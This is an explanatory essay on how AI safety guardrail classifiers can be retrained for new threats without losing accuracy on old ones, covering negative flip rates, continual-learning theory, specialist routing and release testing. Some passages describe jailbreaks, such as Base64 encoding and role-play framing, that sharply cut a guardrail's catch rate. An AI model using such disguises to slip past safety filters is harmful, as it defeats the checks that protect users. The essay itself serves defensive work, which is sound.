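# Can safety guardrails be fine-tuned on new threats without getting worse on old ones?

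## How safety guardrails are updated and what "no regression" can mean

A safety guardrail is a separate classifier that labels an AI system's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Developers can also train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, but changing that training means changing the weights of a large model, which is expensive, and there is no second check if an attacker gets past it. So companies run a smaller model alongside the large one. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such guardrail, which the Chinese security company Sangfor runs in production. It has 1.7 billion parameters, and the open guardrails it is compared with in the paper have between 0.6 and 9 billion.

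Guardrails go out of date, so their owners have to retrain or otherwise update them. An update can cause a regression, which is a loss of performance on an earlier distribution, meaning the kinds of traffic, attacks and harms, with their labels, that the guardrail handled before. A regression can be missed harm or wrongly blocked harmless traffic. Whether any update method can rule this out depends largely on what "no regression" means, and people use the phrase for at least four different claims.

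### From score to verdict

Many current guardrails are language models fine-tuned to answer with one word. Llama Guard, an open guardrail family from Meta, writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a token is the unit of text that a language model produces at each step). Before it produces a token, the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each candidate. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, convert the two logits into a score between 0 and 1:

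$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b - a}}$$

Here s is the score, a is the logit for "unsafe" and b is the logit for "safe". The verdict is "unsafe" if the score reaches a threshold τ, and "safe" otherwise. If a is 0.8 below b, the score is 0.31, so the guardrail blocks the input at τ = 0.3 and passes it at τ = 0.5, with the same weights. *TWGuard* (2026) derives a score from Llama Guard's first token in much the same way. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag.

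Lowering the threshold raises the true positive rate, which is the share of harmful inputs flagged. It also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs flagged. Owners mostly care about thresholds where the false positive rate is very small, because most traffic is harmless. At a false positive rate of 1%, a guardrail that receives a million harmless requests a day wrongly blocks 10,000 of them.

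### Why owners have to update

Some attacks are new only in form, because the attacker has disguised a request that the guardrail would normally catch. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, which blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. When the prompts were rewritten using each of three jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse), it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. The 12% was for Base64, a standard encoding that turns a sentence into a string of letters and digits. A hundred prompts is a small sample, but a drop from 72% to 12% is far too large to be noise.

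Other threats are new in content but look ordinary. A bank using Sangfor's guardrail noticed that it let through requests for help with gambling. When Ming and colleagues tested the deployed version on this category, it caught about 43% of the harmful requests. On a different threat, jailbreaks framed as role-play, the same version caught 97% of the harmful inputs but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. An unfamiliar threat can therefore make a guardrail miss too many harmful inputs or flag too many harmless ones, and an update that fixes one problem can easily overcorrect and cause the other.

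The owner may also change the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier learns the policy only from labelled training examples, so changing the policy requires retraining. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to make this less laborious. The developers keep a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, edit it when a new threat appears, and use it to generate new labelled training data.

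### Ways to update

The retraining method that takes the fewest resources is incremental fine-tuning, where the owner continues training the deployed model on new data with little or none of the old. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama Guard 2. They started from a few observed jailbreaks, had a language model write about a thousand variants of each attack strategy, added an equal number of harmless prompts, and trained for one pass over the data. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights fixed, so removing the adapter restores the old model. While the adapter is in place, it can still change old behaviour, because its weights take part in the computation for every input. The effect can be the same as catastrophic forgetting, where training on new data overwrites earlier learning.

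The obvious fix is replay, which mixes a sample of old data into the new. It works only if the owner kept the old data, and someone has to choose how much of it to use and which parts.

Cumulative retraining goes further and starts again from the base model on all the data kept so far. In each round, Sangfor's system generates about 4,000 examples of the new threat and keeps 50 to 70% of them, mostly those that the deployed version gets wrong or is unsure about, before retraining. Ming and colleagues give two reasons for this approach: the old threats stay in the training data, and if a round goes badly the team can revert without carrying anything forward. But the new model can still make different mistakes on old inputs, even though it trained on old data. Tasks that share one set of weights may also conflict, and this interference can remain however complete the data are.

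Interference is the main argument for splitting a guardrail into specialist models. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains five specialists, each for one domain of threats (agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, social risks). Another model, the router, selects which specialists examine each input. If it selects none, the system passes the input as safe. If it selects several, the system reports every violation that any of them finds. To add a domain, the team trains one new specialist, leaves the existing ones unchanged, and updates the router on a 20% sample of data from all domains.

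The frozen specialists behave exactly as before on any input that reaches them, but the updated router can change which inputs do. It may stop sending some old attack to the specialist that used to catch it, and the new specialist may flag harmless inputs that previously passed. The 20% sample is itself a form of replay, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on it.

An owner can also leave all the weights alone and change what surrounds them. Peng and colleagues tried several versions of this:

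- regular expressions, which are text patterns that block any prompt they match;
- a small separate classifier trained on numerical representations of known attacks;
- a store of past attacks, from which the system copies the five most similar to each new prompt into the guardrail's context as examples.

If an owner adds pattern rules in front of an unchanged guardrail and either one can block, every harmful input that the old version caught is guaranteed to still be caught. The only possible regression is newly blocked harmless traffic. However, pattern rules have limited coverage. Ming and colleagues argue that a truly new attack form matches none of the accumulated rules, and that a memory of past attacks generalises weakly to variants. Stored examples also lack the guarantee that pattern rules have, because placing different examples in the context can change the verdict on an old input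 even when the model's weights stay the same.

Some guardrails take the policy as input with every request, along with the content to classify, so developers can revise the policy without any training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. OpenAI reports that the model is slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it.

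### Four meanings of "no regression"

A claim that an update caused no regression could mean any of the following.

1. **Per example:** the new version gets no example wrong that the old version got right.
2. **Per test set:** on no named test set does the score fall by more than a margin fixed in advance.
3. **Statistical:** the error rate on the earlier distribution as a whole, including traffic that nobody tested, does not rise, with a stated confidence such as 95%.
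4. **Adversarial:** no input that an adversary could choose, and that the old version would have caught, gets past the new one.

People who build guardrails usually mean the per-test-set claim. Sangfor's release rule is an explicit example. It uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) and recall (the true positive rate). A new version may ship if its F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and, on each earlier threat scenario, no more than 5 points below the previous version's. This is a sensible engineering rule, but quite a permissive one. Because each version is compared only with the previous one, several releases could in principle each lose a few points on the same scenario and all pass. F1 can also hide a trade between the two kinds of error, such as catching more harmful prompts but annoying users by blocking more harmless ones.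 Suppose a guardrail is tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. If it misses 10 harmful prompts and blocks 10 harmless ones, its F1 is 90. A successor that misses 5 and blocks 16 also has an F1 of about 90.

The per-example claim comes from research on updating image classifiers. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term negative flip for an example that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong, and they measure regression by the negative flip rate:

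$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right)$$

N is the number of test examples, y is the correct label, ŷ is the label each version of the guardrail assigns, and the bold 1 equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose an owner tests a guardrail on 1,000 prompts before and after an update, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

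| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 |

The update fixed 50 prompts and broke 30, so the negative flip rate is 30 / 1,000, or 3%. The accuracy figures show only the net gain of 20. Of the new version's 80 errors, 30 are new to users.

This example is typical. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image classifier, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those disagreements are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy. They also found a 3% negative flip rate when they replaced a very old architecture with a much more accurate one. Cumulative retraining can have the same effect. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates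 by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining a deployed classifier on a larger dataset improves it overall but produces many negative flips.

How much a 3% negative flip rate matters depends on the two versions' error rates, so Yan and colleagues also report a relative rate. They divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions made errors independently, which is the old version's accuracy times the new version's error rate. In the example, the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.08, or 7.2%. The relative rate is therefore about 42%, which means the two versions share many of their errors but far from all.

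Some flips also matter more than others. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, argue that a new error can do more harm than fixing an old one does good, because people have learned where they can rely on the old system. For a guardrail, the harm also depends on the prompt, since a negative flip lets an attack through if the prompt is harmful and blocks a legitimate user if it is harmless. An owner would want the 30 flips in the table split into these two kinds before making a decision.

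Taken literally, the per-example claim means a negative flip rate of zero. An owner can always achieve that by keeping the old model, but for a real update researchers tend to accept a weaker condition. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that constrains the rate to be zero or at most some constant, then relaxes that constraint into an extra term in the training objective. A rate of zero on 1,000 test prompts also doesn't establish that the rate is zero on other prompts.

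The statistical claim is about the traffic those prompts came from. It is weaker than the per-example claim in that it allows any number of flips from right to wrong, as long as at least as many go from wrong to right. But supporting it takes a representative sample and a margin of error, which the per-example claim doesn't need. "We saw no drop on our benchmarks" is usually a claim about the test set alone, with no margin of error, though it sounds like a statistical claim.

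A low average error rate over traffic gives little assurance against an attacker. If one phrasing in a million gets past the new version, the error rate barely changes, but anyone who finds that phrasing can use it every time. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, adapt the negative flip to this situation. For each test image, they fix a range of small changes an attacker may make, then attack the old and new models separately. They count a robustness negative flip when the attack finds a change in that range that fools the new model but none that fools the old one. They observed such flips even when the new model was more robust on average.

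Applying this to guardrails raises two difficulties. First, failing to find an attack on the old version does not prove that none exists, so the measurement depends on how strong the attack is. Second, it is hard to decide what range of changes to allow for text. A slight change to every pixel leaves an image looking the same, but Base64 changes almost every character of a prompt while keeping the request intact. A security team would probably most like to hear the adversarial claim, but it is by far the hardest of the four to support.

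### Changes that only look like regressions

All of these measures compare verdicts with correct labels, and those labels change when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guardrails on cases where the same image calls for different decisions under different rules. *SingGuard* (2026) bases the verdict on the active policy, so a risk the policy does not cover may count as safe, while any newly added rule must take effect.

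When the policy changes, the guardrail's owner has to relabel the old test set under the current policy before counting negative flips. Suppose that 12 of the 30 negative flips in the table are prompts about gambling, which the old policy allowed and the new one forbids. The new version blocks them, which is correct under the new labels, so the 12 become improvements and the negative flip rate falls to 1.8%. OpenAI did something similar when it scored gpt-oss-safeguard on a moderation test set from 2022 and adapted one of its policies to account for later changes. A team could abuse relabelling by explaining away an awkward flip as a change of policy, so it helps to have the new policy in writing before anyone sees the results.

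An update can also shift a guardrail's scores without changing how it ranks inputs. If an update multiplies every score by 0.8, a harmful prompt that used to score 0.6 now scores 0.48 and falls below a threshold of 0.5. This is a real regression at the old threshold, but lowering the threshold to 0.4 restores every old verdict. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns users that custom rules based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) similarly notes that a guardrail can rank unsafe examples well near its threshold even when its probabilities are unreliable.

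If some harmful prompts now score below harmless ones they used to outrank, no single threshold will restore both the old true positive rate and the old false positive rate. Evaluators can check for this by setting each version's threshold to give the same false positive rate and then comparing their true positive rates. Peng and colleagues similarly reset the threshold after fine-tuning so that the system refused as often as before. However, they did this on the training set, and a system can refuse the same number of prompts as before while refusing different ones. If a guardrail covers many domains and its scores shift by different amounts in each, a new threshold that restores performance in one domain may worsen it in another.

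Some guardrails leave little room for this repair. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When its false positive rate was held to 1%, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall.

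## What theory can and cannot guarantee

An example with two weights shows how an update can make a guardrail miss attacks it used to block. Suppose the guardrail represents each prompt as two numbers, multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get a score. It blocks the prompt if the score is at least 0.5. Before the update, its weights are (1, 0), so only the first number affects the score. An old attack, A, has the numbers (1, 1), and a new harmless prompt, B, has the numbers (1, 0). Both score 1, so the guardrail blocks both, which is correct for A and wrong for B.

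The owner tries to fix B with incremental fine-tuning. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights in small steps that reduce the error. In a linear model like this one, it lowers a prompt's score by subtracting a multiple of the prompt's numbers from the weights. Subtracting 0.6 times B leaves weights of (0.4, 0). B now scores 0.4 and passes, but A also scores 0.4, so the attack gets through.

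The training step never involved A. Its score fell because A overlaps with B:

$$\Delta s(A) = -\eta\,(A \cdot B)$$

Here η is the step size, 0.6, and A · B is the inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, giving 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. So A's score falls by 0.6. If the inner product were zero, A's score would not change. For a small step in a neural network, the same formula holds approximately, with A and B replaced by the gradients of the two scores (how much each score changes as each weight changes). Fixing false positives is probably riskiest for attacks that closely resemble harmless traffic, because the inner product of the two tends to be large.

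The loss was avoidable, because weights of (0.4, 0.6) give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.4. Replay reaches these weights in two more updates. After the first update A is misclassified, so the owner adds 0.6 times A, which gives (1, 0.6). B is then misclassified again, so the owner subtracts 0.6 times B, which gives (0.4, 0.6).

The owner could also use orthogonal gradient descent, which stores A and removes from each update the part that would change A's score. What remains of B is (0.5, −0.5), and subtracting 1.2 times that moves the weights to (0.4, 0.6) in one step while A's score stays at exactly 1. The method limits later learning, because each independent input the owner protects removes one direction in which the weights can move. This guardrail has only two directions, so after protecting A and one other independent input it could learn nothing more.

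Sometimes no weights can block every harmful prompt and allow every harmless one. Suppose a harmless prompt has the numbers (2, 2). Its score is always twice A's, so any weights that block A also block it. To remove this interference, the owner needs a model with more capacity, such as one that uses a third number on which the two prompts differ.

### What it takes never to forget

Continual learning is the study of models that learn tasks one after another. For a guardrail, a task would be one domain of threats or one round of updates. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) asks what a learning algorithm would need in order never to forget. For each task, the paper considers the set of all settings of the weights that are good enough by a standard the user chooses, such as an average loss below some limit. An algorithm avoids forgetting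 if its weights always lie in the overlap of the sets for all the tasks so far. In the two-weight example, the good weights for A are those that add up to at least 0.5, and the good weights for B are those where the first weight is below 0.5. The weights (0.4, 0.6) are in both sets.

Their result on memory is more useful for guardrail owners. They prove that an algorithm that never forgets must have what they call perfect memory. It must be able to reconstruct, from whatever it carries forward, all the settings of the weights that are still good on every earlier task. (If no task could ever distinguish two settings, keeping one of them is enough.) In the example, an owner who kept only the weights (1, 0) cannot tell that moving to (0.4, 0) loses A while moving to (0.4, 0.6) keeps it. The old model's weights record only one solution, and the owner needs to know about the others.

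The proof depends on future tasks being varied enough that any of the remaining solutions could turn out to be the only one that works. If an owner knew that new threats would come from a narrow family, the guardrail could retain less information about old ones, but relying on this seems risky because attackers choose the threats.

Knoblauch and colleagues also prove that learning without forgetting is in general NP-hard. No known algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The researchers show that finding weights that suit all the tasks is at least as hard as deciding whether two sets overlap, which can be very hard if the sets have complicated shapes.

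The result concerns the worst case over all possible task sequences, so I would not draw strong conclusions from it about any particular guardrail.

Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate the hardness result with a linear model whose error must stay below a limit on every example. If the owner has kept all the old examples, finding suitable weights for such a model is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. The difficulty must therefore come from how the algorithm stores earlier solutions, or from more complicated models. The result helps explain why no general training recipe comes with a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a given update will fail.

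Both results concern the examples in the training data, so an algorithm could meet the standard perfectly and still do badly on old attacks that nobody had collected.

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, avoid the hardness result by assuming that at least one setting of the weights achieves the lowest possible loss on every task at once. Their ideal learner finds all the best settings for the first task, keeps those that are also best for the second, and so on. It never forgets, because every setting it keeps is still among the best for all earlier tasks. They call it ideal because nobody can currently build it for a deep network, where finding even one best setting is difficult.

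The same assumption supports cumulative retraining. Under it, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal prove that minimising the weighted sum of the losses on all tasks gives exactly the settings that the ideal learner would find, whatever weight each task gets. An owner can roughly check whether this guarantee applies by changing the balance between old and new data. If the model's fit to either changes, the tasks conflict or training has stopped short of the best solution, and the guarantee does not apply.

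The ideal learner can still fail if the tasks conflict. In one of the paper's examples, two linear tasks have no solution in common, and the learner stays with the solutions to the first task and never learns the second. A guardrail that behaved this way would remain fully protected against old threats but would gain no protection against the new one.

A model can sometimes remember old tasks perfectly without keeping the raw data. For linear regression, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal show that it is enough to store one good solution and a list of the directions in which the weights can move without affecting old tasks. This storage doesn't grow as tasks arrive. Several methods for deep networks approximate the list layer by layer, but they lose the exact guarantee, so keeping old data remains the obvious substitute.

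### A guarantee that limits learning

A neural network's owner can get a firm guarantee without keeping old data if they accept limits on how far the weights can move. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk et al., 2022) gives each weight an interval instead of a single value. Together the intervals form a box in the space of possible weights. After training on a task, the method shrinks the box until even the worst weights inside it would classify a chosen share of the training examples correctly. Later training can move the weights only within the box, and each new box must fit inside the previous one.

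To find the worst case, the method passes whole intervals through the network and calculates the lowest and highest value each layer could produce. In one experiment, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, and the researchers set the guaranteed share to 95% of that. Accuracy on the first task's training data could then not fall below about 90.5%, whatever tasks came later. The guarantee covers each training example that even the worst weights get right.

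In the two-weight example, this method would prevent the owner from fixing B. Any box that contains both the current weights (1, 0) and the good weights (0.4, 0.6) also contains the corner (0.4, 0), where A gets through. A box that protects A therefore can't contain both sets of weights.

The experiments show a similar drawback. The setting closest to a guardrail uses the same two labels for every task and doesn't tell the network which task an input belongs to. On handwritten digits split into five such tasks, the method's final accuracy averaged 77.8%, compared with 99.0% for training on all the tasks together. On small photographs it averaged 69.5%, compared with 90.5%. The gap was much smaller on images of clothing, where the method averaged 92.7%, compared with 96.4%.

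Wołczyk and colleagues tested small networks, and they warn that the box could shrink to nothing in very deep networks or over long sequences of tasks. They also acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the training set. Their work is better seen as evidence that such guarantees are possible than as a method ready for use on a guardrail with billions of weights.

### From stored examples to live traffic

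To say anything about traffic that nobody collected, a theorem has to connect the loss on a sample to the loss on the distribution that the sample came from. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal do this for their ideal learner. With high probability, its expected loss on each task is no more than ζ above the lowest achievable. Leaving out constants and minor terms, the size of ζ is

$$\zeta \approx \sqrt{\frac{n \log n}{m}}$$

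where n is the number of weights and m is the number of examples from that task. The old version can't have done better than the lowest achievable loss, so an update raises the expected loss on an old task by at most ζ. This is close to the statistical meaning of "no regression", with ζ as the margin.

The bound provides no usable assurance at this scale, because ζ is small only when m is much larger than n log n. For a guardrail with 1.7 billion weights, like Sangfor's, n log n is about 36 billion, and Sangfor generates about 4,000 examples per round. Training only an adapter with 10 million weights would reduce n log n to about 160 million, which is still far more than the number of examples. The bound gives no reason to expect failure either, since large models often generalise far better than bounds like this suggest.

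The number is so large because the bound has to hold for every possible setting of the weights at once. When an owner tests one finished model on fresh examples, it no longer matters how many weights the model has.

The theorem also requires the examples to be independent draws from the distribution the owner cares about. If a language model wrote the training attacks, the guarantee would cover the attacks this model tends to write, and real attackers may write different ones.

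Replay has a weaker guarantee than a learner that constrains each task separately. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal analyse a relaxed version of their learner that keeps the training loss on every old task within ζ of its minimum, and they bound its expected loss on each task. For replay, they bound only the sum of the losses over all tasks. With ten domains and a ζ of 0.02 for each, the relaxed learner's loss can be at most 0.02 above the best achievable loss in any domain. Replay's total loss can be at most 0.20 above the best achievable total, but all of that excess could fall on one domain. This gives an owner who uses replay a theoretical reason to check each domain as well as the average.

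According to the same analysis, storing more old examples helps, but halving the error term takes roughly four times as many. The bound doesn't depend on which examples the owner stores, as long as they are a random sample. Choosing examples more carefully may still help in practice, but this theory doesn't show that it does.

None of these theorems covers the adversarial claim. In the two-weight example, the new weights (0.4, 0.6) handle both A and B correctly. But suppose there is another attack, with the numbers (1, 0.1), that nobody has stored. The old weights gave it a score of 1 and blocked it, while the new weights give it 0.46 and let it through. Any scorer whose output changes smoothly will have this problem, because once it lets B through, it also lets through everything sufficiently close to B. No property of the training method can determine whether any of those nearby inputs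 are harmful, because that depends on language and attackers.

### Freezing specialists moves the problem to the router

If shared weights cause forgetting, an obvious solution is to give each task its own. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) says this can avoid conflict between tasks entirely, provided that the system is told which task each input belongs to. Freezing a task's parameters then keeps their output on any given input unchanged, even if an adversary designed the input, which is a stronger guarantee than any of the theorems about shared weights provide.

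However, prompts don't arrive with a label that gives their domain. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, show what follows from this by splitting the problem into recognising the task and solving it:

$$P(\text{task } k,\ \text{class } j \mid x) = P(\text{task } k \mid x) \times P(\text{class } j \mid x,\ \text{task } k)$$

Here x is the input. They measure performance by cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so the losses from recognising the task and solving it can be added. If the first is at most δ and the second is at most ε, the whole system's loss is at most δ + ε. They also prove the converse, that a system with a low overall loss must be good at both parts. These results hold for any trained classifier and for individual inputs. But they only relate the performance of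 the parts to that of the whole, and don't guarantee that either part is good.

A drop in the router's recall lowers the whole system's recall, even if no specialist changes. Suppose the router sends 98% of the harmful inputs in some domain to the right specialist, which catches 97% of those it receives. The system then catches 0.98 × 0.97 = 95.06% of them. If the owner adds a new domain and updates the router, and the router's recall on the old domain falls to 95%, the system catches only 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.15%. Out of 10,000 harmful inputs in the old domain, it misses 291 more than before.

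This calculation needs the specialist's recall on the inputs that reach it. If the 97% comes from a test on all harmful inputs in the domain, multiplying is correct only when the router's misses and the specialist's misses are unrelated. Without that assumption, the system's recall could be between 0.95 and 0.97 before the update, and between 0.92 and 0.95 after it.

Kim and colleagues assume that every task has its own classes and that no input belongs to two tasks. Guardrails break both assumptions, which sometimes helps. All the specialists use the same two labels, so if the router sends a request for malware to the physical-harm specialist, that specialist may flag it anyway. If other specialists catch 30% of the misrouted inputs, recall in the example falls from 0.957 to 0.937, a slightly smaller drop than if they caught none. On the other hand, most traffic is harmless and belongs to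 no threat domain, a case their setup doesn't include. So good recognition and good specialists are still enough for a good guardrail, but perfect recognition isn't strictly necessary.

### Why recognition is difficult

*Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions* (2023) explains why using the most confident specialist's output, which would avoid training a router, works poorly for image classifiers. Neural networks tend to be highly confident even on inputs unlike their training data. A cybersecurity specialist could therefore give a high-confidence verdict on a prompt about explosives.

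Kim and colleagues prove that recognising the task is closely tied to out-of-distribution detection, which here means each specialist detecting inputs outside its own domain. If every specialist does this well, the owner can combine their answers into a good router. But *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) argues that standard detectors aren't the best choice for this, because they were designed for a different problem and ignore useful information about the other tasks. To use that information, the owner has to store some of it, so the router still needs memory.

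Theory on mixtures of experts, models where a router sends each input to one of several sub-networks (the experts), raises a further problem with updating the router. *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified version where the tasks are linear regressions. In each round, one task arrives from a fixed pool, the router sends its data to one expert, and both the expert and the router learn from it. With enough experts, each one eventually specialises in one task or a group of similar tasks, and average forgetting then shrinks towards zero.

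This works only if the router stops learning at the right time. Early on, training pushes apart the scores the router gives to experts with different specialities, which lets it choose correctly. If training continues long enough, the scores move back together and the router starts choosing the wrong experts. Li and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with six tasks over 2,000 rounds. Errors settled close to zero when they stopped updating the router and swung widely when they didn't. They also found that adding more experts than needed only delayed convergence.

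There are two reasons not to rely on this result for guardrails. First, its measure of forgetting tests each old task on the specialist that originally handled it, so it wouldn't count an old attack that the router now sends to the wrong specialist. Such misrouting is the regression that matters most when the specialists are frozen. Second, the result assumes a fixed pool of tasks, so the router can stop learning once it has learned them all. But a guardrail owner who adds a new domain has to change the routing, or no input will reach the new specialist.

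### Designs that protect every old detection

The simplest way to avoid the router's mistakes is to drop the router, run all the specialists every time, and let any one of them block the input. Adding a specialist then can't undo an old detection. Like the pattern rules in front of an unchanged guardrail, this design meets the adversarial claim for missed harm, as long as the old specialists, their thresholds and everything else around them stay the same.

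Blocking every input that any specialist flags means blocking more harmless traffic. If five specialists each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, together they wrongly block 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of harmless inputs. The total is 1% if their errors coincide completely and 5% if they never coincide. To keep it at 1% with independent errors, each specialist would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%, which would usually mean catching fewer attacks. The owner also has to pay for five models to process every input.

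An option that takes less compute is to freeze the old routing and specialists and train a separate gate, a small classifier that decides only whether the new specialist should also examine an input. The system still detects everything it did before, because the old paths are unchanged. The number of added false positives depends on how much harmless traffic the gate sends to the new specialist. If 5% of harmless traffic reaches the specialist, which wrongly flags 1% of that, the overall false positive rate rises by at most 0.05 percentage points.

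Neither design can fix an old false positive. In the two-weight example, B stays blocked however many specialists the owner adds, because the old scorer still blocks it. An exception for prompts identical to B would leave every other verdict unchanged, but slightly reworded versions of B would still be blocked. An exception broad enough to cover rewordings could also let attacks through, so the owner has to choose between guaranteeing that old attacks stay blocked and learning to allow prompts like B.

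The table sets out what each design can achieve in principle.

| Design | Strongest form of "no regression" | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental fine-tuning without old data | None in general | Little memory, but no protection wherever old and new inputs overlap |
| Replay | Statistical, as a bound on the total loss over all domains | A random sample of old data, far larger than is practical for a useful bound |
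| Cumulative retraining | Per example on the stored data, if one set of weights fits everything and training finds it | All the old data, and enough capacity to avoid interference |
| Weight intervals | Per example, for the training examples that even the worst allowed weights get right | Less ability to learn with each update |
| Frozen specialists with a retrained router | None for the whole system, although each specialist's outputs are fixed | More models, and old data for the router |
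| Frozen specialists that all run, or frozen routing with a gate for each new specialist | Adversarial for missed harm, none for false positives | More computation, more blocked harmless traffic, and no way to correct old false positives |

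## What testing before release can establish

The owner can test a new version directly, whatever method was used to train it. The test needs a held-out set of examples not used in training, which should be a random sample of the traffic the owner cares about.

### How many examples a clean result needs

Suppose a guardrail catches all n harmful prompts in the held-out set. Its true miss rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

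$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a guardrail catches all of 3,000 harmful prompts, the owner can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 0.1% of prompts like these. A clean result on 100 prompts would only show that it misses no more than about 3%. The same calculation applies to negative flips. If an update causes none in 1,000 prompts, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which is 3,000 new errors a day for a guardrail that receives a million requests daily.

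A single miss raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the owner would need about 4,700 prompts to support the same 0.1%.

For a bound on missed harm, n counts only harmful prompts, which are rare in live traffic. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, finding 3,000 harmful ones means labelling about three million requests. Owners therefore tend to use prompts from public benchmarks, hired attackers or language models, and the bound then applies to the prompts those sources produce.

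The prompts also have to be independent, and generated attacks usually aren't. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 100 rewrites of each of 30 attack strategies. If the guardrail catches one rewrite of a strategy, it will probably catch the others, so the extra rewrites add little information. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 prompts provide as much information as about 59 independent ones, and the bound is 5% instead of 0.1%. When the guardrail catches everything, ρ can't be estimated from the results because they don't vary. So a cautious owner would use the number of strategies, 30, as the sample size, which gives a bound of about 10%.

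### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Most updates change some verdicts in each direction. In the earlier example, an update to a guardrail caused 30 negative flips in 1,000 prompts and fixed 50 old errors, for a gain of 2 percentage points. If b is the number of negative flips and c is the number of fixes, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

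This gives an interval of about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the update probably improved overall accuracy. If the owner had tested the two versions on separate samples of 1,000 prompts and found the same accuracies, the interval would have been about −0.5 to 4.5 points, which is inconclusive. Using the same prompts for both versions removes the noise from one sample being harder than the other.

Comparing two versions on the same prompts also saves labelling. A guardrail gives one of two verdicts, so when two versions disagree, exactly one is right. If they disagree on 80 of 1,000 unlabelled prompts, the owner needs to label only those 80 to compare their accuracy. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses this method to test each new version of a model automatically. The system's users often wanted to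 require both that accuracy improve and that only a limited share of predictions, such as 10%, change. Every negative flip is a changed prediction, so the second requirement limits the negative flip rate without any labels.

The prompts still have to be a fair sample. Testing only on attacks that the old version caught can reveal negative flips but not fixes, and testing only on attacks that it missed has the opposite problem.

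An overall gain can also hide a loss on harmful prompts. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are half harmful and half harmless, and the flips divide like this:

| | Negative flips | Fixes | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500 harmful prompts** | 20 | 15 | −1 point | −3.3 to 1.3 |
| **500 harmless prompts** | 10 | 35 | +5 points | 2.4 to 7.6 |

The update clearly reduced false positives, but it may have cost up to about 3 points of the true positive rate.

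### Showing that a loss is small enough

A team might report that the true positive rate in this example "did not change significantly", because the interval includes zero. This is weak evidence of safety, because a smaller test set gives a wider interval, which is more likely to include zero.

A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring evidence that any loss is small. The owner sets a margin in advance, and the new version passes only if the data rule out a larger loss, so a small test set makes it harder to pass. Here the update would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 2, since the loss could be as large as 3.3 points.

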